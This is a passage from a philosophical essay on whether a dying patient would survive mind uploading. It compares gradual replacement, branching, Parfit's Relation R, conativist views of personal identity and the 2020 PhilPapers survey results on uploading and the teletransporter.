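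The optimistic argument begins with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same work. After one month he is surely still Dave, and the second month seems no more dangerous than the first. Identity is transitive: if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. So after 100 months, when he has no neurons left, he is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say in which month he died, and Chalmers can then divide that month's work into smaller steps, down to a single neuron. If replacing one neuron could kill a person, people might be dying of ordinary cell loss without noticing.

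A critic could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, so the critic would have to explain why that isn't slowly killing us.

Chalmers then imagines a shorter operation that takes a few hours while Dave stays awake. If no single replacement interrupts his stream of consciousness, one stream runs throughout, and Chalmers regards that as an extremely strong basis for saying that one person has survived. It is hard to see why shortening the operation to minutes, or even seconds, would make it worse. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. If Dave would survive that, he would apparently survive a destructive scan.

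The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the arguments has a false premise. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat non-destructive uploading as a kind of division, in which Dave continues as both the original and the upload. He thinks the pessimist should insist that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement matter to whether the person survives. A ship whose planks are replaced one at a time is still the old ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

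### One patient and two emulations

Suppose a scan destroys the patient's brain, and a technician uses the scan to start an emulation on each of two computers. Call the patient P and the emulations A and B. If P is the same person as A and the same person as B, then A and B are the same person. But A may be watching the sea while B is asleep, and the technician could switch off A and leave B running. A and B are therefore two people, and P cannot be both. There is also no reason for P to be A rather than B, since both came from the same scan at the same moment.

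One response is that a person survives only if she does not branch. P would have survived as A if the technician had started only one computer, but because he started two, she is dead. This view is consistent, but it makes her survival depend on events that do not affect A. A patient who believed it would have good reason to ask the company to delete its backups. The rule is even stranger when the scan does no damage. Applied strictly, it implies that a healthy woman could cease to exist because a computer next door had begun to run her emulation, even though a woman with her body and all her memories was still there.

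Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory avoids that result by identifying the original person with the candidate that most closely continues her. The woman on the bed is a closer continuer than the emulation, so the emulation is the original person only if there is no woman on the bed. If the only candidates are two equally close emulations, neither is the original person. Someone who accepts this theory can reject Chalmers's second premise, but then DigiDave's identity depends on whether BioDave is alive. Chalmers says some people will find this unacceptable.

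A second response is that people can branch. Wiley (2023) defends this view in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, and Michael Cerullo defended it before him. Wiley compares uploading to cell division, which leaves two cells with an equal claim to descend from the first. In his view, neither person is "the copy", although one body is older. He deals with the logical problem by treating personal identity as a one-way relation from a later person to an earlier one. A and B can then each truly claim to have been the patient without being each other, just as two sisters can have the same mother.

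Wiley therefore thinks we should ask only who someone used to be, and he calls asking who you will become "essentially a nonsense question". But the patient needs to ask it, because she has to decide before the scan and wants to know whether she can look forward to A's mornings by the sea. Wiley's relation is useful to her only if it gives her a reason to look forward to them, and if it does, it seems to add only the word "identity" to the third response.

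That response comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) influenced most of this debate. Parfit discussed the teletransporter, which raises much the same question as a destructive scan, but his argument about what matters in survival depends on a case in which one person divides into two without any copying.

Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat severe epilepsy, and everyone agrees that the patient survives. If surgeons could transplant one half of your brain into a new body after the other half had died, you would probably expect to survive that too. Now suppose both halves are healthy and the surgeons transplant them into different bodies. Two people wake up with your memories and character. You cannot be identical to both, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be you. Strictly speaking, then, you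 no longer exist. But each of them has exactly what would have counted as your survival if the other transplant had failed, so it would be strange to think that this outcome is as bad for you as both transplants failing.

Parfit concluded that Relation R, the continuation of a person's memories, intentions and character, is what matters in survival, rather than identity. One person can have this relation to two later people. A patient who agrees with him can accept that the emulation will not strictly be her and still consent to uploading without feeling that she is giving anything up.

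In *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis at Caltech, Taveira (2025) imagines a crash victim with a few hours to live who can either have her mind uploaded or undergo a dangerous operation to move her brain into another body. Taveira recommends the upload, arguing that psychological continuity matters and keeping the same substance does not. Someone who thinks that a person goes where her living brain goes should choose the operation instead.

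Parfit's view is hardest to accept when the scan does no damage and the patient wakes up still dying. Her emulation has all her memories up to the scan, so she will apparently lose only the few days since. Yet she may be terrified of dying, and the emulation will feel none of that terror. She could fairly doubt that her relation to the emulation includes everything she cared about, since she still has to face death alone. Chalmers also worries that if Dave survives as both BioDave, the original, and DigiDave, the emulation, it is unclear whether DigiDave has the same rights as BioDave.

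The table applies each view to three cases.

| | Scan destroys the brain, one emulation | Scan spares the brain, one emulation | Scan destroys the brain, two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view | She dies | She survives in her own body | She dies |
| No survival with branching | She survives | Neither later person is her | She dies |
| Closest continuer | She survives | She survives in her own body | A tie, so she dies |
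| People can branch | She survives | She survives as both | She survives as both |
| Parfit | She keeps what matters | She keeps what matters, twice over | She keeps what matters, twice over |

The offer to the dying patient falls in the first column, where every view except the biological one is favourable. So she needs to choose among the other four only if she expects the company to run a second copy. The other columns still matter to her choice, because a view that gives absurd answers there may also be wrong about her case.

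### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Selective optimists would accept gradual replacement of their neurons but refuse scan-and-copy, because they think only scan-and-copy would kill them, even if both procedures worked perfectly. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue against this view in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. To make the comparison fair, they imagine using the scan to build a network of artificial neurons identical, down to the last atom, to the one gradual replacement would leave in the skull. They then connect the two procedures through a third, instant replacement. An artificial neuron is placed beside each real one and learns its behaviour. Then someone flips a master switch, and all the artificial neurons take over at once.

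Scan-and-copy and instant replacement differ mainly in distance. Schneider and Joe Corabi objected that a person moving from a brain to a computer would have to jump without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene reply that replacing neurons in place also involves jumps. An artificial neuron cannot occupy the same spot as the neuron it replaces, so each neuron's function moves 10 to 100 micrometres. Across a brain's 86 billion neurons, even moves of 10 micrometres add up to 860 kilometres.

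That total is a little misleading, since a train that carries 500 passengers forward one metre has not travelled 500 metres. But the argument doesn't depend on the total. If a jump of 10 micrometres is harmless and a jump of 10 metres is fatal, then there is either an exact distance at which the patient dies or a range in which the result is partly her and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, because the finished brain is the same wherever it is.

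Wiley and Koene make the same argument about speed. The robots would have to replace 10,000 neurons a second to finish a whole brain in 100 days, and a million a second to finish in one day. If slow replacement saves the patient and instant replacement kills her, there must again be either a fatal speed or a range of speeds at which she partly survives, and no test could detect either. They conclude that she survives all three procedures or none. They favour the view that she survives, but a convinced pessimist could equally use their argument to refuse the robots.

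Wiley and Koene's argument that no boundary separates fast from slow replacement may look like the old puzzle about a heap of sand, in which nobody can say which grain makes the difference. They reply that everyone agrees a mound is a heap and a single grain is not, whereas people disagree about whether the two kinds of uploading differ at all. That is true, but the heap still shows that two ends can differ even when nobody can find the boundary between them. The lack of a boundary between fast and slow replacement therefore does not show that they are equally safe. Wiley and Koene are left with an appeal to simplicity, which is that we should not suppose speed matters without a reason.

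A popular reason for thinking that a person would survive gradual replacement is that the patient can stay awake throughout. Wiley answers that neurons stop working below about 21°C, yet doctors have revived people whose bodies had cooled to less than 14°C. By his account, one of them went an hour without a single nerve impulse. Nobody thinks a different person woke up. An unbroken stream of consciousness may be strong evidence of survival, as Chalmers says, but survival evidently doesn't require one.

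Those patients did keep their brains, and this is closer to the reason Weber gives. He agrees that speed doesn't matter in itself, but he sees it as a sign of something that does. If a garage replaces your car's worn parts over the years, you still have the same car, but if it throws away every part overnight and assembles the same model from new ones, you have a different car. With gradual replacement, the car's condition today results mostly from the condition of that same car yesterday. Philosophers call this immanent causation, and Weber thinks nothing can last without enough of it. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust, putting every grain back in its old place would produce a replica, not the original statue.

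Weber argues that the patient's old brain still has influence after gradual replacement, even though none of her original neurons remain, because new parts become old parts once they have worked alongside the rest for a while. In his example, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If workers replace one part per unit of time, then after ten units 97 of the parts are old, and they do 97 per cent of the work of producing the object's next state. The figure is 85 per cent at five parts per unit, 70 per cent at ten, and zero if the workers replace everything at once.

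On this account, gradual replacement leaves the patient with a single brain whose material slowly changes. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy give her mind to a second brain, no part of which ever worked in the first. If she survives only as long as her own brain continues to support her mind, she can survive gradual replacement but not the other two procedures. Weber also objects that Wiley and Koene rely too much on all the procedures having the same result. How the result came about matters too, because a future person who exactly resembled you but had no causal connection with you would not be you.

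Weber accepts that there will be borderline cases in which it is indeterminate whether the patient has survived. He thinks this seems impossible only because we imagine our own survival from the inside, and nobody can imagine half having an experience. He does not claim to have proved that gradual replacement is survivable, but he does show that preferring it is not a fallacy, since anyone who thinks she needs to keep her brain has a reason to prefer it. Someone who holds the pattern view does not have that reason, because she does not think she needs the same brain.

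Nobody knows how long an artificial neuron would take to become part of a brain, so it is also unclear how much protection a given speed would provide. By the arithmetic of Weber's example, if each neuron took an hour, about 4 per cent of the brain would count as new at the end of a one-day operation. If each took a day, the whole brain would count as new, and the operation would offer no more protection than the scan.

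### Faxes, novels and paintings

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that gradual replacement is not uploading. He argues that uploading must work like a fax machine, which sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper while the original stays where it is. Only information about the patient's brain reaches the computer, so she can get there only if she is that information.

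Information is abstract and can have many instances at once, whereas a brain or a sheet of paper is a concrete object that can be in only one place at a time. Goldwater illustrates the difference with a novelist and a painter. The novelist need not worry if every printed copy of her book burns, provided somebody has scanned it. If the painter's canvas burns, a scan will give him much less comfort, because it preserves only an image of the painting. If the patient is like a novel, she can survive as an emulation, and a thousand emulations would all have an equal claim to be her, but if she is like a painting, an emulation is at best an excellent reproduction.

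Most theories of personal identity treat a person as a particular thing, like a painting, so a copy would not be the same person. They describe a person as a soul, an animal, or something that an animal's body constitutes. Goldwater argues that even theories based on memory usually treat a person as a particular thing. Their defenders often imagine a brain transplant, in which someone's memories move to a new body along with the organ that stores them. This does not show that a person could survive if only the information in the brain were transferred. Treating a person as a series of stages spread out over time does not show this either. It lets us count the patient's life and the emulation's as one long object, but Goldwater points out that we can join the early stages of a trout to the later stages of a turkey in the same way, without the trout having become a turkey.

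Goldwater accepts for the sake of argument that a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious, which does not weaken his objection. Computationalism leaves open whether the patient is a computation in the way Beethoven's Fifth is a piece of music or in the way last night's performance of it was. That performance ended when the orchestra stopped, even if another orchestra began to play the same notes elsewhere. To conclude that the patient survives, a computationalist has to add the claim that she is like the symphony rather than a single performance of it.

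Wiley thinks that a person's mind and memories up to a given moment are what philosophers call a type, and he compares them to the Fifth Symphony. There is only one Fifth Symphony, the type, but there are thousands of recordings and manuscripts of it, which are its tokens. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also relies on the distinction between types and tokens to allow a person to branch.

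A common objection to the view that people are abstract objects is that abstract objects don't do anything, whereas people run, quarrel and fall in love. Goldwater takes no side on the view itself, but he thinks this objection can be answered. Someone who believes she is an immaterial soul can still say that she runs fast, meaning that her body does. Parfit thought it inappropriate to love a type as one loves a person, but Goldwater replies that people do love symphonies. *Downloading Hauskeller* (2013), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, reports a different doubt from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. Two people reading *Ulysses* at the same moment may have the same contents in their minds, but they don't become one person. The example is weak because an emulation would share the original person's whole life, rather than just a page of reading.

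Change is a more serious problem. Wiley says that two emulations become different types as soon as they have different experiences. By that standard, the patient is a different type on Tuesday than she was on Monday. Some relation between the two types must therefore make her the same person on both days, and calling her a type does not settle whether a scan can preserve that relation.

Goldwater's distinction also counts against Chalmers's optimistic argument. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit does not fax it, however quickly you work. In the same way, he argues, replacing the parts of a brain at any speed produces a cyborg and does not transmit a mind to a computer. This is convincing when the artificial neurons stay in the skull, but less so in the version where the robots transfer the processing to a computer by radio, because the patient's mind would then be running outside her head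 even though nobody had scanned and copied her in one go.

The difference matters to her because her body is failing. An artificial brain that stayed inside it would be little help.

### The emulation's own word

When the emulation starts, the patient's brother will probably ask whether it is really her. It will sincerely say yes, because it will remember signing the form and lying down in the scanner, and will find itself in a new place, much as she would have if the procedure had saved her.

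But a new person with her memories would also say "It's me". Suppose the brother thought there was a 40 per cent chance that she would survive. If the emulation is equally certain to say this whether or not she has survived, he should still think 40 per cent after hearing it. The answer is some evidence that the scan was accurate, because an emulation that didn't recognise him would suggest a bad scan, but it is no evidence that the emulation is her unless her own attitude helps to determine whether she survives, as some philosophers believe.

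Two emulations made from one scan would both claim to be the patient. If personal identity is ordinary numerical identity, at least one of them would be wrong, and questioning them would not reveal which.

After a non-destructive scan, the woman on the bed may say that the procedure failed because she is still there. Wiley argues that people who believe her and dismiss the emulation have assumed what they set out to prove. He is right that her evidence is no better than the emulation's. Even if the patient had branched, one of the two resulting people would find herself on the bed and feel that nothing had happened. This also weakens Schneider's example of Jake Sullivan, who would have reached the same conclusion when he climbed out of the scanner even if he had been one of two equal branches.

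Wiley goes further and claims that neither person could be sure which one she was. The technicians could give the emulation a simulated room that looked just like the scanning room, and put a virtual-reality headset on the woman in the bed so that she seemed to have moved. Interviews and brain scans wouldn't help, since both people would have the same memories and neural functions.

Wiley nevertheless uses the emulation's sense of its own past to decide who it used to be. If a future person feels that she survived uploading as you, he writes, "then congratulations". That feeling isn't enough on its own, because a deluded man can sincerely believe he remembers being Napoleon, so Wiley also requires real continuity of memory. But his case for survival then rests on that continuity, and someone who holds the biological view can accept that the emulation has it and still deny that the patient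 is alive.

Gradual replacement would produce the same kind of testimony. Chalmers expects friends who have been through it to convince people that they survived, just as he expects them to convince people that they are conscious. But they would give the same testimony if each of them had replaced somebody who died. They couldn't tell by introspection which had happened, because they would remember their old lives either way.

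## Whether survival depends on what a person cares about

After questioning the emulation, the patient's brother may know everything about the scan that anyone could find out. He knows it was accurate, he is satisfied that the emulation is conscious, and he has seen his sister's body. He may still wonder whether she survived. If that depends on a soul or some other further fact, he is missing information, but if there is no such fact, it is hard to say what he is still wondering about.

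In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe two people, Martha and Phyllida. Martha thinks she would survive teletransportation, while Phyllida, who is attached to her body, thinks that she herself would not. They agree about what the machine does, about every physical and psychological link between the person who steps in and the person who steps out, and about what "survival" means in English. Neither believes in souls, and neither can point to anything the other has overlooked. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller infer that the women differ only in what they want from the future, and that each may be right about herself. On this attitude-dependent view, whether a person survives an event depends partly on her own concerns and practices.

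A follower of Parfit could agree that the women care about different things but say that identity is a separate question. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller don't want to separate the two. They think that whatever survival is, it had better be what we care about when we care about surviving.

People also come close to this idea in informal discussion. On an online forum, one poster, unpersuaded by the forum's apparent near-consensus in favour of uploading, proposed a test in which all life on Earth will end tomorrow. You can press a button that uploads you to a safe place, where you will be practically immortal, but your original mind will first go through what feels like a thousand years of intense agony. The poster hoped this would show why it is hard to accept that the upload is you.

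One commenter replied that the upload and the body would both be the person who pressed the button. That person would both die and survive, and would soon deeply regret pressing it and also be enormously grateful. Another commenter, who also counted both as the same person, thought the remaining problem was one of preference and could understand people who would not press the button. A third person expected to refuse and suspected that refusing might be a sign of irrationality.

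The commenter who mentioned preference had already decided that the upload was the same person, and left only the choice of whether to take the deal to preference. Similarly, the widower believed he would wake up in the computer but declined anyway. On Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view, preferences help determine whether the upload is you in the first place. The agony also makes the test hard to interpret, since a person might refuse simply because the deal involves too much suffering. One commenter said the answer would be the same if the body dissolved painlessly and the upload suffered instead.

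### Persons and nations

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2004), in *How to be a Conventional Person*, compare persons to nations. A nation needs a territory and inhabitants, but it also needs people to follow certain practices, such as respecting its borders. If everyone stopped, the land and the inhabitants would still be there, but the nation would not. They argue that a person is likewise a conscious being together with certain practices. The most important is anticipating some future being's life and caring about it as one's own. A human being who had no such concern, made no plans and regarded nothing as belonging to her would be a conscious organism but not a person.

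We rarely notice these practices because body and mind normally continue together, and almost everyone cares about a future being who has both. A destructive scan separates the two, and existing practices don't cover that case, so there may be no answer to whether the person survives until people develop a practice that does. This would explain why, in puzzle cases, several candidates seem equally good for being the original person.

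Braddon-Mitchell and Miller call the practices conventions, but the word can mislead because it suggests a choice like which side of the road to drive on, which doesn't matter as long as everyone makes the same one. Phyllida cares enormously which future being she can look forward to, and evolution may have hard-wired some of these concerns. Miller (2009) explains in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism* that identity can be conventional simply in the sense that what counts as the same person can vary with the practices of different times and communities.

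The pair's later paper, which discusses Martha and Phyllida, uses "conations" to mean desires and similar attitudes. The pair divide a life into short stages and say that two stages belong to the same person when a suitable relation, such as psychological or physical continuity, connects them and the person wants that relation or otherwise cares about it in the right way. The central attitude is anticipation, the way we look forward to tomorrow's party or dread tomorrow's injection. They take anticipation to be basic and explain survival in terms of it. On their account, the machine would kill Phyllida because she cannot look forward to anything beyond it, whereas we would ordinarily say that she dreads the machine because it would kill her.

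*Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024), a survey of such theories, distinguishes strong from weak versions and private from public ones. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's is strong, because attitudes partly determine how long a person lasts, and private, because the attitudes are her own. Kovacs defends a weak version in *Diachronic Self-making*. He thinks that our attitudes don't affect how long any object lasts, but that what we think about ourselves determines which object we refer to as "I". Suppose one object ends when a patient's brain stops working and another continues through her emulation. Phyllida's "I" would then refer to the first kind of object and Martha's to the second. This avoids the idea that desires bring objects into existence, but a patient might object that it only explains what "I" refers to, when she wanted to know whether she would live.

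### Johnston's Hibernators

Mark Johnston took a more extreme view in *Surviving Death* (2010). In one of his examples, retold in Kazez's *Surviving Death (3)* (2010), a tribe called the Hibernators is awake for nine months of the year and sleeps through the winter. The Hibernators believe that falling asleep is like dying and that a different person wakes up in spring, and they leave provisions and instructions for that person. Johnston argues that nothing independent of such beliefs and practices could show that the Hibernators are mistaken.

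Kazez doubts that the tribe could keep this up. The Sally who wakes remembers what last year's Sally did, and if last year's Sally learned to ride a motorcycle, this year's can ride one. The Hibernators would need a special word for such a close relation, and Kazez suspects that one of them would eventually realise that she had been the earlier Sally all along. If so, people can't arrange their concerns in just any way. The same pressure might affect Phyllida's neighbours, since an accurate emulation would also have the original person's memories and skills.

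Luper's *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* sets out Johnston's argument, which starts from the possibility that different communities could have different patterns of self-concern that survive any amount of rational scrutiny. Johnston holds that it makes no sense to call identity simply relative, and that facts about identity cannot lie beyond all possible evidence. He thinks the best explanation is that our responses help determine who we are, just as people's responses to a surface help determine that it is red. We have assumed that nature determines which future person each of us will be, and that we should therefore care about that person's interests. Johnston reverses this, so that the future people whose interests we treat as our own are the people we will be. He calls us "Protean" because which people we treat this way can change.

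Johnston concludes that an extremely good person, who gives everyone's interests the same weight as her own, literally survives in the people who live after her. On this view, she would not need to be uploaded to survive death. Luper observes that very few people are this good. Belshaw (2010), in a review also called *Surviving Death*, asks whether Johnston can show that anyone literally survives in other people's lives.

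Braddon-Mitchell and Miller can avoid this result because they distinguish caring about someone from anticipating that person's experiences. Their character Freddie cares as much about his girlfriend's future as about his own, but he does not expect to feel her toothache. Likewise, a mother who would give her life for her children does not survive in them just because she loves them.

### Martha and Phyllida in the scanner

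Suppose both women are dying and the doctor offers each a destructive scan. The scans are equally accurate and both emulations are conscious. If there are no souls, what a person looks forward to depends on her brain, so the women's brains cannot be exactly alike. Suppose their brains differ only in whatever makes Martha care that her memories and character continue, and Phyllida care that her living brain does.

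| | Martha | Phyllida |
|---|---|---|
| Do her memories and character continue? | Yes | Yes |
| Does her living brain continue? | No | No |
| What must continue for her to look forward to a future life? | Her memories and character | Her living brain |
| Does she survive? | Yes | No |

The first two rows are the same for both women, so a scientist could not explain the difference in the last row by comparing the scans with the emulations. Martha may still try to persuade Phyllida to accept the scan, because by Martha's standard it would save them both. But if Martha understands the theory, she will recognise that what Phyllida says about herself is true by Phyllida's standard, and that nothing else could show which standard is correct.

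On a public version of the view, Martha could survive uploading and Phyllida could not, even if their brains were exactly alike, because of how other people behaved. This could happen if Martha's community treated emulations as the people whose brains had been scanned, while Phyllida's treated them as new people.

This also changes the earlier calculation, in which the patient's 0.5 for survival brought her total to 0.28. If Martha shares the patient's estimates for accuracy and consciousness but is sure of her own concerns and of the theory, her figure for survival is 1 and her total is 0.56. Phyllida's figure for survival is 0, and so is her total. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that being the same person comes in degrees. Someone who imagines herself with severe dementia, for example, may feel that the person with dementia would be her, but not entirely. On this view, a patient between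 Martha and Phyllida might still write 0.5, but the number could measure how far she identifies with the emulation instead of her uncertainty about a hidden fact.

### Whether wanting can make it so

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's view avoids the absurd result that people could live forever by wishing hard enough. On their view, what a person cares about only determines which existing relations count as survival for that person. If the scan loses Martha's memories, her desire to continue through them does not bring them back.

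The concern must also be one that a person could have if she were fully rational and knew the relevant facts. Freddie may have persuaded himself that he can look forward to being a dustbin, but dustbins have no experiences, and no one who understood this could look forward to being one. The same condition could change Phyllida's result. Her dread of the scan does not count if it rests only on a false belief that the scan will garble her memories, but it does count if it comes from a basic desire to keep her brain. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller agree with Hume that basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. Someone who thinks that reason requires particular basic desires could accept the rest of their theory but conclude that all fully rational patients would have the same fate.

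People also cannot choose their concerns at will. Belshaw reports that even Johnston's Protean people cannot change what they are overnight, and a dying patient has only a few days. But concerns sometimes change. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine a student who is prepared to use the teletransporter after one eloquent lecture and refuses after the next. Suppose Phyllida's scan is booked for Wednesday, and on Tuesday she could take a pill that would make her look forward to the emulation's life as Martha does.

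Phyllida would survive the scan after taking the pill, but the pill may not save the woman who decides on Monday to take it. On the version of the theory that Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer, a person's concerns at a given time determine which later stages are hers from the standpoint of that time. On Monday, Phyllida cares only about her living brain. By that standard, she is alive on Tuesday and dies in the scanner on Wednesday, whether or not she takes the pill. The pill can save her by Monday's standard only if she is already willing on Monday to let her later concerns decide what she survives, which the theory allows. Otherwise, the most she can do is give her Tuesday self a future that she will want on Tuesday.

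What a person cares about might also change after the scan. If Phyllida's emulation is accurate, it will share her attachment to a living brain, so it should deny that it is Phyllida. But it will also remember her childhood, and after a few weeks it may come to regard that childhood as its own. Phyllida would then have survived the scan by the emulation's standard, but not by the one she held before it.

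Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept both verdicts. The relation can hold from one standpoint and fail from the other, and they think there is no fact about who the person is apart from what some person-stage cares about. This at least gives Phyllida a clear answer when she decides, because the emulation's later feelings can't change what is true by her present standard.

Johnston (2024) argues in *Surviving Death, Again* that if later attitudes can determine whether someone survived an earlier event, then the number of people who existed at the earlier time depends on what happened afterwards. If the emulation's change of attitude creates a second, longer-lived person who shared Phyllida's hospital bed, how many people lay in the bed on Wednesday depends on what a computer did the following month. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller could answer that the number of people, like everything else about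 identity, depends on the standpoint. That answer is consistent, but it will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks a nurse could have counted the people in the bed on Wednesday.

A person's concerns can also conflict at a single time. One commenter in the forum discussion identified with the upload intellectually but not emotionally. Reflection might resolve such a conflict, or the person might identify with the upload to some degree. If a patient had no relevant desires, a strict version of the theory would imply that there was no fact about whether she would survive.

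Phyllida's family may care about different things than she does. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe a man who cares only about psychological continuity and wants doctors to use his organs if he falls into a permanent vegetative state. His family instead keeps his body alive, visits him and reads to him. The philosopher Marya Schechtman, who gives great weight to how other people treat someone, would say that he has survived. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller find it unpalatable that his own concerns have so little influence on whether he survives. They suggest that "same person" has one meaning when someone thinks about her own future and another when other people decide how to treat her. On this view, Phyllida's brother could welcome the emulation as his sister, and a court could give it her savings, even though she would be dead in the sense that matters to her own decision.

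### If one patient is mistaken

A realist about personal identity thinks that our practices never determine whether someone survives, so at least one of the two women is wrong about what the scan would do to her. If the biological view is true, Martha is about to die by mistake. If the pattern view is true, Phyllida is about to refuse a treatment that would save her life, and her dread, however sincere, does not affect whether she would survive the scan.

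Merricks (2001), in *Realism about Personal Identity Over Time*, asks who "honestly fears death by paradigm shift". If practices determine survival, a revolution in our concepts could apparently kill healthy people. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that announcing a new convention would not kill anyone. If a government declared that brown-haired people were not persons, brown-haired people would still make plans and look forward to things. They would cease to be persons only if they gradually lost every such attitude, a consequence Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept.

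Merricks also objects that the theory is circular, because it says conventions create persons, who would have to exist already to create the conventions. Its defenders reply that simpler practices came first. Our ancestors could have cared about their own futures before there were any persons, much as squirrels store nuts for the winter.

These replies show that the theory is coherent, but not that it is true. Its main support is that Martha and Phyllida could know all the facts and still disagree, but a realist will deny that they know all the facts. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller stipulate that nothing else remains to be known, so their example cannot establish that. Real disputes may persist for another reason. *Alienation and the Alleged Separateness of Persons* (2004) points out that common sense supports both sides, because we think of ourselves as human animals and also as reflective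 beings whose lives could in principle diverge from an animal's. Two people who each relied on a different one of these views could argue forever even if one of them was right.

Johnston has since given up the Protean view for a further-fact view. He now holds that we are essentially "embodied wills", subjects who can value things and act to secure them, and that we survive only if the same will continues. On this view, what Martha and Phyllida can survive depends on what they essentially are, not on their different concerns. Johnston argues that his present body is not essential to him, so he might in principle exist in another.

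He changed his mind partly for moral reasons. He argues that if a person is nothing more than connected stages, other beings, which he calls "personites", share parts of that person's life. Some of them would be innocent of what the person later did, and our moral practices cannot treat them fairly. This is awkward for Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, who are willing to count many overlapping persons in what looks like one life. Positing a further fact beyond the stages would avoid the problem, but then Phyllida could not tell from the scan or the emulation's behaviour whether her will had reached the computer.

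Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also concede something to the realist. Their student can ask whether she is right to care about one future being and not another, and this seems to be a real question. If her desires simply determined the answer, it would be hard to see what she was asking. They suggest that her ordinary concept of the same person covers how to treat someone who is the same person, but not how to tell who that is. If she then discovers that no deeper fact settles who that is, they think she should revise the concept and let her considered desires determine the answer. Phyllida could accept that advice only after she had given up looking for a deeper fact, and she might reasonably want to keep looking until the day of the scan.

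## What professional philosophers answer

Martha and Phyllida are invented, but philosophers who know the arguments disagree in much the same way, and more of them side with Phyllida. The main evidence is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who also argued for gradual replacement. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly faculty members in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). Everyone received 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from 60 others, and could then answer the remaining 50.

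PhilPapers' *Survey questions* words the uploading question, one of the 60, as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of the 1,017 philosophers whose answers counted, 27.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 54.2 per cent death. The other 18.4 per cent gave different answers, for example that they were undecided or that there was no fact of the matter. Philosophers who agree with Braddon-Mitchell and Miller that the answer varies from person to person might well be among them.

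The wording doesn't specify how the brain is replaced. "Replaced" could mean that robots take over from the neurons one by one or that a scanner destroys the whole brain, and a selective optimist would answer differently in the two cases. The answers also don't show why anyone chose "death". The vet, who expects the emulation to feel nothing, and the woman with the twin, who expects it to be someone else, would both have chosen it. The widower would have chosen "survival", although he doesn't want to be uploaded.

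The table shows these answers alongside others from the same survey. Some philosophers endorsed more than one view of consciousness or identity, so the number who answered each of those questions is approximate.

| Question | Answer | Chose it | Answered the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Survival | 279 | 1,017 | 27.5% |
| | Death | 551 | 1,017 | 54.2% |
| Teletransporter, new matter | Survival | 555 | 1,576 | 35.2% |
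| | Death | 631 | 1,576 | 40.1% |
| Personal identity | Psychological view | 705 | about 1,610 | 43.7% |
| | Biological view | 308 | about 1,610 | 19.1% |
| | Further-fact view | 240 | about 1,610 | 14.9% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism | 337 | about 1,020 | 33.0% |
| Future AI systems | Some are conscious | 428 | about 1,090 | 39.2% |
| Chinese Room | Understands | 184 | about 1,030 | 17.8% |
| Immortality | Would choose it | 500 | about 1,110 | 44.9% |

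The gap between 35.2 and 27.5 per cent doesn't show that about 8 per cent of philosophers think they would survive the teletransporter but not uploading. Over 500 more people answered the teletransporter question than the uploading question. Even if the same people had answered both, the subtraction would be correct only if everyone who accepted uploading also accepted the teletransporter. Nor does subtracting the uploading figure from the conscious AI figure give the share who believe in machine minds but not in surviving as one, because the philosophers who accept uploading and those who accept conscious AI might overlap almost completely or hardly at all.

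Agar argued that we should be modest about our opinion when many well-informed people disagree with it. The survey partly supports him, since 67.1 per cent of those asked about the Chinese Room agreed with Searle that it doesn't understand. But more philosophers accepted than rejected that some future AI systems would be conscious (39.2 against 26.8 per cent), so many who agree with Searle about the room may not share his general doubts about machines.

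A very modest patient could adopt the profession's opinion. About 34 per cent of philosophers chose survival, excluding the "other" answers. Taken as a probability, that is too low for the healthy woman with 40 years to live, who needed 40 per cent even if she valued all her years equally, but far more than the dying patient needed. This is a crude way to get a probability, because a philosopher who leaned slightly towards death counts as much as one who was certain of it. Bourget and Chalmers themselves also do not claim that philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

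### Whether belief in machine minds predicts acceptance

If computationalists are the people who accept uploading, philosophers who think that machines can have minds should mostly choose survival. The survey had no question about computationalism itself, and the nearest ones, on functionalism, the Chinese Room and conscious AI, are imperfect substitutes. Functionalists, for example, think that consciousness depends on what a mental state does, but some may believe that only a living body can have states that do it.

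To compare answers, Bourget and Chalmers gave each one a score from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it, with 0 for neutral answers such as "agnostic". They then calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Zero means that one answer gives no help in predicting the other by a straight-line rule, and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. Their list of the strongest correlations includes three for survival by uploading:

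| Other answer | Correlation with survival by uploading | Philosophers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Survival by teletransporter | 0.65 | 806 |
| Psychological view of identity | 0.36 | 733 |
| Consciousness in AI systems | 0.36 | 768 |

Functionalism, physicalism and the belief that the Chinese Room understands are not on the list. Since the list goes down to 0.35, their correlations with uploading are presumably no stronger than that.

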